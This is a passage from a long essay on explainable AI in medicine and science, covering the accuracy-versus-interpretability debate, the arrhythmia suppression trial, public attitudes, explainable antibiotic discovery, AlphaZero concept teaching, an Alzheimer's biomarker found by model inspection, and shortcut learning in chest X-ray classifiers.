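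The argument is weakest where it assumes that a readable model is less accurate. Rudin denies that it has to be, and on the pneumonia records it wasn't. Blackman and Veerapen answer that explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best explainable model can't beat the best model overall. That is true, but developers never have the best possible model, only the best one they could find with their data and time. London's charge of prejudice is fair only where someone has tried a readable model and found that it does worse.

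### The arrhythmia trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is an even clearer case of a plausible theory misleading doctors. Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for death from heart disease and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Doctors reasoned that because the extra beats were linked to sudden death, a drug that suppressed them should save lives. A pilot study of 500 patients tested whether drugs could suppress the beats safely, but according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, it was too small to show any effect on deaths.

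In the main trial, described in *Preliminary report* (1989), investigators recruited 2,309 survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine and checking the result with a portable heart monitor. They succeeded with 1,727 patients, or 75%, and randomly assigned only these to the active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded to a drug as the theory predicted.

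After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Echt and colleagues later published a fuller count:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
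| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia in the first place. The investigators continued the trial with moricizine but stopped that part early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that too many patients died of heart causes in their first two weeks on the drug, and that there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

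Echt and colleagues could not explain why encainide and flecainide killed patients who had arrhythmias after a heart attack, but doctors still had good reason to stop prescribing the drugs to these patients. London argues similarly that doctors had good reason to prescribe lithium because it helped patients, even though no one knew how it worked.

But the trial is also evidence against relying on predictive accuracy alone. Extra heartbeats did predict death, and a model that used them to rank patients by risk could have scored well on past records. The mistake was to assume that suppressing the extra heartbeats would remove the danger. The trial exposed this mistake by counting deaths with and without the drug. A model's high AUC on old records doesn't show that changing one of its predictors would make patients safer.

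### Three questions that share the word "why"

Suppose a model rates a heart patient as high risk. A doctor who asks why might want to know what in the record and the calculation produced the score, what is wrong with the patient's heart that puts him at risk, or why she should act on the score, for instance by prescribing a drug. "He has many extra heartbeats" could be a completely faithful answer to the first question, but it would not show that the extra beats endanger him, and the trial showed that they were no reason to prescribe flecainide. Rudin makes a similar distinction when she uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works.

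The distinction weakens the comparison with lithium, because not knowing how a drug works in the body is different from not knowing why a network gave its answer. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who objects that a doctor who doesn't know how lithium works still knows what she took into account when she decided to prescribe it. So lithium shows that doctors may act without knowing how a drug works. To show that they may also act on advice whose basis nobody knows, London has to rely on his claim that doctors' own judgement is opaque. That claim is plausible, but a colleague can at least question a doctor about a particular patient, even if the answers are partly rationalisation.

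In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use a distinction from philosophy to separate how a model works from whether acting on its output is justified. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has an infection. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that a patient placed low in a queue for kidneys is owed a justification, such as how much each patient needs a kidney and is likely to benefit. They also argue that a model that is reliable and justifiable can be trusted without being explained. But a justification may depend on facts about the model. If part of it is that race played no role, someone has to check this by examining the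 model or testing its outputs.

Current methods often can't show even what a model is responding to. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that these methods are unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. A heat map on an X-ray shows which region mattered to the model, but that region may contain both infected lung and the edge of the heart, and the map doesn't show which of them the model responded to. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing the model thoroughly, including on data from outside the institution that built it, as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations.

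Methods for tabular data have a similar weakness. LIME, one of the most widely used, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model that gives the same answer as the original model for that person. Babic and colleagues compare this to drawing a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The line may fit well there, but another patient needs a different line, and neither shows the shape of the curve. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of the field, adds that such explanations do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes.

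Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring systems to catch flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks. This is easier than advising on one patient, because an auditor can look at thousands of explanations and follow up a suspicious pattern with other tests.

### How a model differs from a drug

A drug is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on local equipment, staff and patients. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who says that people can usually expect the results of a drug trial to hold in ordinary practice, but that a model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but it couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there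 was poor.

Blackman and Veerapen respond that this problem lies in the model and its training data, and that developers can reveal it by disclosing how they built the model. They are probably right about the Thai hospital, where staff did not need an explanation to see that images were ungradable. A harder case is a model that keeps giving confident answers after they have stopped being right. Local testing can show that something is wrong, and an explanation might then help identify the cause. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines generalisation to new settings or good joint decisions by clinicians and machines.

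A doctor also has to apply general evidence to one person. If the lithium trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnic group, the doctor can take that into account. Blackman and Veerapen point out that the doctor can compare the patient with the people in a model's training data in the same way. This works for characteristics that the developers have listed, but less well for a network that reads images, because a different make of scanner might matter more than the patient's age, and the doctor may not know that.

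They also argue that a doctor with other information about the best treatment can weigh the model's advice against it, while a doctor without any couldn't judge an explanation anyway. This argument seems incomplete, because an explanation might show that the advice depended on another patient's blood result, and a doctor could spot this without having her own view of the treatment.

Patients may have their own reasons to want an explanation. London's position is easier to defend for consent, since patients who agree to take lithium need to know its risks and benefits but not how it works. Blackman and Veerapen add that patients already consent to treatment for conditions whose cause nobody knows. Others in their review reply that explaining how a doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis shows respect for the patient and can make the diagnosis easier to accept.

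The comparison with drugs doesn't help when someone wants to contest a decision, because a drug doesn't decide who gets treated. Whether or not the law requires reasons, someone who has been turned down for a transplant needs to know what counted against him before he can say that the decision was wrong, and the model's average accuracy doesn't give him that information. Blackman and Veerapen say that the person who makes the final decision can supply the reasons. That is true only if the person really makes it, because a committee that simply follows the model's score has no reason to give except the score.

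### Reliability and the decision to act

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable: checks against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether results are artefacts of the model, a record of how earlier uses turned out, and expert judgement. A hospital could use all four to assess a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, even if nobody there knew how the program worked inside.

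They doubt that explanations can do the same job, because the method that produces an explanation is another algorithm, which users understand no better than the first. If users need an explanation before they can trust a model, they should need another before they can trust the explanation. This is a good objection to post hoc methods, but it doesn't apply to the additive model of pneumonia risk, whose curves are the calculation itself.

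Durán and Jongsma think trusting a result isn't enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, for safety. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the prediction but disagree about which risk to accept, and neither a more accurate model nor a better explanation of it would settle that disagreement.

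The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and questions whether there is a "black box problem" at all. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a way to do something else, such as justify a decision or avoid discrimination. If so, they should pursue that goal directly, and insisting on interpretability only limits which methods they can use. The invented loan example earlier supports her, since a table of mistakes by group was enough to show the unequal treatment. Her advice is harder to follow when nobody knows what to look for, which is why the Pittsburgh team wanted a model they could read.

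### What people choose when they can't have both

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put the choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme instead of charging them. For each use they chose between a system that was less accurate than human experts but explained itself fully, one that matched the experts and explained itself partly, and one that beat the experts but gave no explanation. The combined votes were:

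| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job applications | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' comments suggest that they valued explanations most where people could use them, for example to help a rejected applicant improve or an offender learn what to change. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where winners need to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came up, though this comparison leaves out the patients who don't get a kidney.

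The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes, as van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. The researchers also set the accuracy figures to make the choices clear, and jurors had to take them as given. A real hospital often can't be sure that a system's accuracy figure holds for its own patients.

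Larger surveys support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When there was no trade-off with accuracy, participants rated explanations as more important for high-stakes decisions and for allocating scarce resources. When they had to trade explainability against accuracy, they preferred accuracy, and more strongly in those same situations. The preference was modest, with the average answer about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. The question also favoured accuracy, since the most explainable option was "not at all accurate".

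Neither study offered a human doctor as an alternative. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 Americans to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and to choose between a specialist and an AI clinic. After weighting to match the population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI. Telling people that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%. Telling them that their own doctor would discuss the results with them and use them in forming an opinion made no significant difference. That promise applied to results from either clinic and did not cover how the AI had reached them. In earlier interviews with 24 patients, most said they would rather see a cancer specialist than use an AI laboratory, even though the interviewers had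 told them it was more accurate.

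## The antibiotic search that asked a model for its reasons

A patient can benefit from an accurate diagnosis without knowing how anyone reached it. Scientists, though, often train a model on a disease or a bacterium to learn something about it. A good test score shows that the model has found a pattern, but not what the pattern is.

### What makes people ask why

*Importance of Interpretability* illustrates how surprise leads to learning with the example of someone who unexpectedly feels sick, works out that it happens whenever he eats certain red berries, and stops eating them. Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation adds that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

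In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*, Liquin and Lombrozo collected "why" questions that people had posted online and asked 867 participants to rate them across three studies. Surprise and novelty predicted how curious participants were about an answer, but the strongest predictors were how much they expected to learn from it and how useful they thought it would be. People may rarely ask why a particular tree is 57 feet tall because they expect the answer to teach them little and be of little use.

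People are much worse at judging whether they have learned anything. In later experiments, the same two psychologists gave participants a fake assessment that supposedly showed which explanations they would learn most from. The explanations were labelled at random, but people found those labelled "high" more satisfying and thought they had learned more from them. Their satisfaction was only modestly and inconsistently related to their scores on real tests of what they had learned.

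In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil found a related error, the illusion of explanatory depth. In their procedure, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, and afterwards gave themselves lower ratings. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Part of this drop in ratings may reflect a general loss of confidence, because in three studies reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, trying to explain a zipper also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood snow.

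*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy access to AI could worsen the illusion of understanding, because people may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. Finding a model's explanation satisfying is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has learned anything. A better check is to use the explanation to predict something new and see whether the prediction holds.

### How the antibiotic search worked

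Felix Wong and colleagues did this kind of check in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024). They sought drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can infect the skin and blood. Its most notorious form, MRSA, resists methicillin and many related drugs.

The researchers first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory and found 512 that stopped the bacterium from growing. They also tested the compounds on human liver, muscle and lung cells, because a compound that poisons those cells too is no use as a medicine.

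Wong and colleagues used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. Each atom and bond starts with a few numbers describing it, such as the atom's element. The network repeatedly updates these numbers using those of the neighbours, so that after a few rounds they also describe the surrounding part of the molecule. It then combines them into a single score between 0 and 1 for how likely the compound is to stop the bacterium. Similar networks scored how likely the compound was to harm human cells. The team averaged the scores of several networks for each task and applied them to 12,076,365 compounds. They kept compounds with high antibiotic scores and low toxicity scores, and excluded those too similar to existing antibiotics.

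Many searches would have stopped at a ranked list, but Wong and colleagues then looked in each remaining compound for what they called a rationale, a small connected piece of the molecule that the network would still score as active by itself. The search for a rationale starts with the whole molecule, removes a bond or a ring from its edge and has the network score what is left. It repeats this until the piece is small. There are far too many sequences of cuts to try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that concentrates on the cuts that have led to high scores so far.

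Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compound of 30 atoms scores 0.80. Cutting off a side chain leaves 22 atoms that score 0.78, and then also cutting off a ring leaves 14 atoms that score 0.70. Any further cut brings the score below 0.10. The 14-atom piece is the rationale, and the high-scoring compounds that contain it form a possible new class of antibiotics.

Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds. Those that stopped *S. aureus* were more common in the classes based on rationales than elsewhere. Two compounds from one class were especially promising because they worked against MRSA, did little harm to human cells, and did not readily lead to resistance. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, this class of compound cut the number of bacteria roughly tenfold.

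The compounds are still a long way from becoming medicines, and most drug candidates never do. The researchers gave their findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit that planned to study the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use, according to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*.

### What the rationales added to a ranked list

An earlier project from the same laboratory found a new antibiotic from a network's ranked list of molecules, without an explanation of the scores. The researchers trained the network on only 2,335 molecules tested against *E. coli*. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* describes how they used it to screen more than 107 million molecules and then tested highly ranked ones that were unlike known antibiotics. One of them, halicin, strongly inhibited *E. coli*. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI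 and Database Mining* adds that halicin works by a new mechanism.

The rationales gave Wong and colleagues a claim about a group of compounds, including some that nobody has made. A chemist who wants to improve a compound can use the rationale to decide which part to keep and which to vary. Laboratory tests could also have shown the claim to be false, if compounds with a rationale had done no better than the rest.

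It is harder to say how much of this required an explanation. Chemists could have grouped the top-ranked compounds by the structures they share, without using the network any further. Those shared structures would include parts that don't affect the score, so the rationales are probably more precise. But the fair comparison is with a chemist who does this grouping well, and the higher success rate among compounds with rationales doesn't show which method is better.

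The rationales are faithful in a narrow sense, because the network does give the fragment a high score. However, the network was trained on whole compounds, and a fragment may be unlike anything in the training data, which would make its score less dependable. Another fragment of the same molecule might also score highly.

A rationale also doesn't show how a compound kills bacteria. The training data recorded whether bacteria grew and whether human cells survived, so the networks probably contained no information about the mechanism. Evidence about the mechanism came from further laboratory work. Wong told the Broad Institute that the compounds seem to disrupt the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria use for energy.

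### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

In chess, researchers can directly measure whether people have learned something from a model. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for ideas that the best human players lacked, then tried to teach those players the ideas.

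The method represents a concept as a direction in the internal numbers of AlphaZero's network. For any position on the board, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play before it chooses one. The direction is a second list of numbers, v. The method searches for a v with as many zeros as possible that makes the weighted sum v · z higher along the chosen line than along a rejected one. This v may represent something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. If the inequality is reversed, v may represent something the plan avoids.

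To filter out candidate concepts that were not worth teaching, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for those concepts about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

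Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
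| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move from Black, then retreats it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the protection of Black's king, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still be better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, and two afterwards.

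The grandmasters' improvement is evidence that they learned something, unlike their compliments ("clever", "very nice"). But they may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A good check is to compare the concept positions with random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues did this when they trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept positions. They didn't do it with the grandmasters, and it would have been hard with only four people.

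The scores may also understate what the players learned. The 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose a different one.

Nobody described the concepts to the players. The researchers describe a few in the paper but warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. So people can apparently learn from a model through well-chosen examples, even when no one can state what the examples have in common.

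### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Biology has no equivalent of AlphaZero's answer key. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, often when they die. The company used Pleiades and blood samples from 81 people, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, to build a classifier that detects the disease from these fragments.

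*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines how Pleiades worked. Goodfire, a company that makes tools for inspecting models, first trained small models to read known properties of a DNA fragment from Pleiades's internal numbers. These models recovered the fragment's length and methylation well, and its place in the genome less well. The internal numbers therefore contain this information, but the classifier might not use it. So Goodfire split the numbers into simpler features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder and traced which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the effect on the diagnosis, and all nine closely followed the fragment's length. This was a surprise because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to fragment length.

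Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 possible inputs, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful when it resampled the training data. It trained a logistic regression on these and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, it built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from.

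| Inputs | AUC in the separate study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, since its interval lies above 0.5. But the two intervals overlap so much that data from 25 people are not enough to establish that fragment length is a better marker than methylation.

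Even a much larger study of this kind would leave it unclear whether fragment length reflects the disease or something else that differs between the groups, such as how staff collected the samples. If it reflects something else, the pattern would be real but its cause misleading, as with asthma in the pneumonia records. Goodfire acknowledges this problem and says that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism. The combined model could not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which suggests that the signal isn't common to all diseases that damage the brain, but the signal could still come from a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples.

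The evidence supports calling this a promising hypothesis, but Goodfire is less careful on its *Life Sciences* page, where the company calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like Pleiades). Goodfire says tests in larger groups are under way, and the trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

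The antibiotic result is stronger than Goodfire's because Wong and colleagues could see what the compounds did when they put them on bacteria and gave them to mice. Goodfire could only check whether the same pattern appeared in other people's blood.

### When a pattern in a model becomes knowledge

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model's opacity limits what we can learn from it less than a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it represents. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even if they can't follow its calculations. She contrasts it with a network that its developers said could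 tell people's sexual orientation from their faces. They took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but there was little independent evidence that the network had detected the effects of those hormones.

Her argument fits the Alzheimer's case well. Even if Goodfire described the classifier correctly, people would still not know whether fragment length has anything to do with the disease. But her argument may understate how much transparency helps earlier, when researchers are choosing which links to test. Without looking inside the classifier, Goodfire would probably have started with methylation, and nobody would now be collecting evidence about fragment length.

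Researchers can sometimes get this kind of guidance from a black box without opening it. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure of how much of the predictable pattern in a dataset an existing theory already captures:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

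The error of a flexible black-box model can stand in for the lowest achievable error. If a naive guess has an error of 10, the theory 4 and the black box 2, the theory is 75% complete, and economists can study the cases where the black box does better to find out what the theory is missing. In several datasets on how people value lotteries, the existing theories were nearly complete. Improving on them would require new information about the people or the choices, and explaining the black box would have added little.

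Even when an explanation suggests something new, researchers have to guard against finding it too satisfying. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientists should treat every explanation as provisional, and recommends preregistration, which means committing to a prediction and a method of analysis before seeing the data. For the Alzheimer's marker, that would mean fixing the 11 measures of fragment length and their weights before anyone analyses the next set of blood samples.

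## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

If staff had stored the Alzheimer's patients' blood differently from everyone else's, a model could have detected the disease from the effects of storage. That would be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well until someone uses it where the pattern doesn't hold. The debugging argument for interpretability is that explanations can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut before then. Medical images are a good test of this argument because each hospital's equipment and habits affect how its images look.

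### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. The study's 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

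The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% in the NIH images and 1.0% in the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, as a Mount Sinai image counted as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned it even as a possibility.

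One network learned from NIH images, one from Mount Sinai images and one from both. Zech and colleagues kept the Indiana images for testing. The AUCs on new images were:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

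The first two networks did significantly worse at each other's hospital than at their own. Their scores in Indiana were also a little lower, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, too few to tell whether that drop was real. The third network had a high score of 0.931 on the combined images, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

A network can do better on the whole than on either part because the AUC compares pairs of patients. About 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose you draw one image of each kind and guess that the one from Mount Sinai has pneumonia. In about 74% of draws, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so you are right. In about 25%, both come from the same hospital and you have to toss a coin. That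 gives an AUC of roughly

0.74 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for a model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But on average, 36 of the 49 squares in each map were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping the corners would not have solved the problem.

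To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each drawn from 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
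| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had equal rates of disease, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those two hospitals. Its scores at the training hospitals rose as their rates became more unequal. Its Indiana scores fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain because Indiana had so few cases.

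The third network had probably learned something about pneumonia, although its score of 0.931 exaggerated how much. It still scored well above 0.5 on each hospital alone, where knowing the hospital is no help because every image comes from the same one, and it had the highest score of the three networks in Indiana. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the study "proved" that the model relied on hospital-specific artifacts "rather than actual pathology".

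The model may also have learned other shortcuts. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

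Explanations had a minor role in this work. The heat maps were made for the network that identified the hospital, while Zech and colleagues found the problem in the pneumonia networks by testing them at other hospitals and varying the training data. They also describe a shortcut that such tests could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would do well in any hospital with many treated patients, but miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who most need a diagnosis.

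### What outside testing and saliency maps each found

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated what those networks had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version 2021).

In the usual training data, all 408 images with COVID-19 came from a collection assembled from scientific publications and websites, and all 112,120 images without it came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

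DeGrave and colleagues first tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and their predictive performance fell by half. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original collection, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. So did the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which suggests that the labels didn't cause the drop.

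These tests showed that the networks were unreliable. To find out what the networks were responding to, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture, the outline of the heart, and arrows drawn on the published images. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw an X-ray from one group so that it resembled those from the other. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders of the image.

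The most convincing evidence came from editing the images. When DeGrave and colleagues moved a marker typical of the COVID-19 images onto an image without the disease, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the reverse swap lowered them. These swaps changed the odds more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds. Experiments like this can show that a prediction depends on a marker, which a saliency map can only suggest.

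DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because a test at another hospital can miss shortcuts that exist at both. In their data, the difference in patients' position appeared in both collections. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both, and a model could use that as a shortcut if more men than women had the disease. This is a strong reason to do more than test at one other hospital. However, researchers reading the maps already had a good idea of what to look for, because Zech and colleagues had pointed to the same markers two years earlier.

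Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one suspicious property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the patients with COVID-19 from those without it, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Researchers can run this kind of check before training a diagnostic model, but they have to think of the property first.

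### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known example of debugging with an explanation is the husky and wolf classifier from Molnar's list of reasons. The researchers built in the fault on purpose, though people often describe it as an accident. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It then predicted "wolf" when a photograph had snow or a light background and "husky" otherwise.

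In one experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as huskies or wolves. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations. For a photograph, LIME hides different patches, measures how the prediction changes, and displays the patches that mattered most, which here were mostly snow.

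After the 27 students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

This shows that an explanation can help people notice a shortcut under favourable conditions. Snow is easy to see and name, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help. The study had no comparison group that looked at the ten photographs a second time without explanations. It also included no sound classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations helped students tell good models from bad ones or just made them more suspicious. The students had nothing else to do, unlike a clinician who sees a saliency map while treating a patient.

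### Maps that hardly depend on the model

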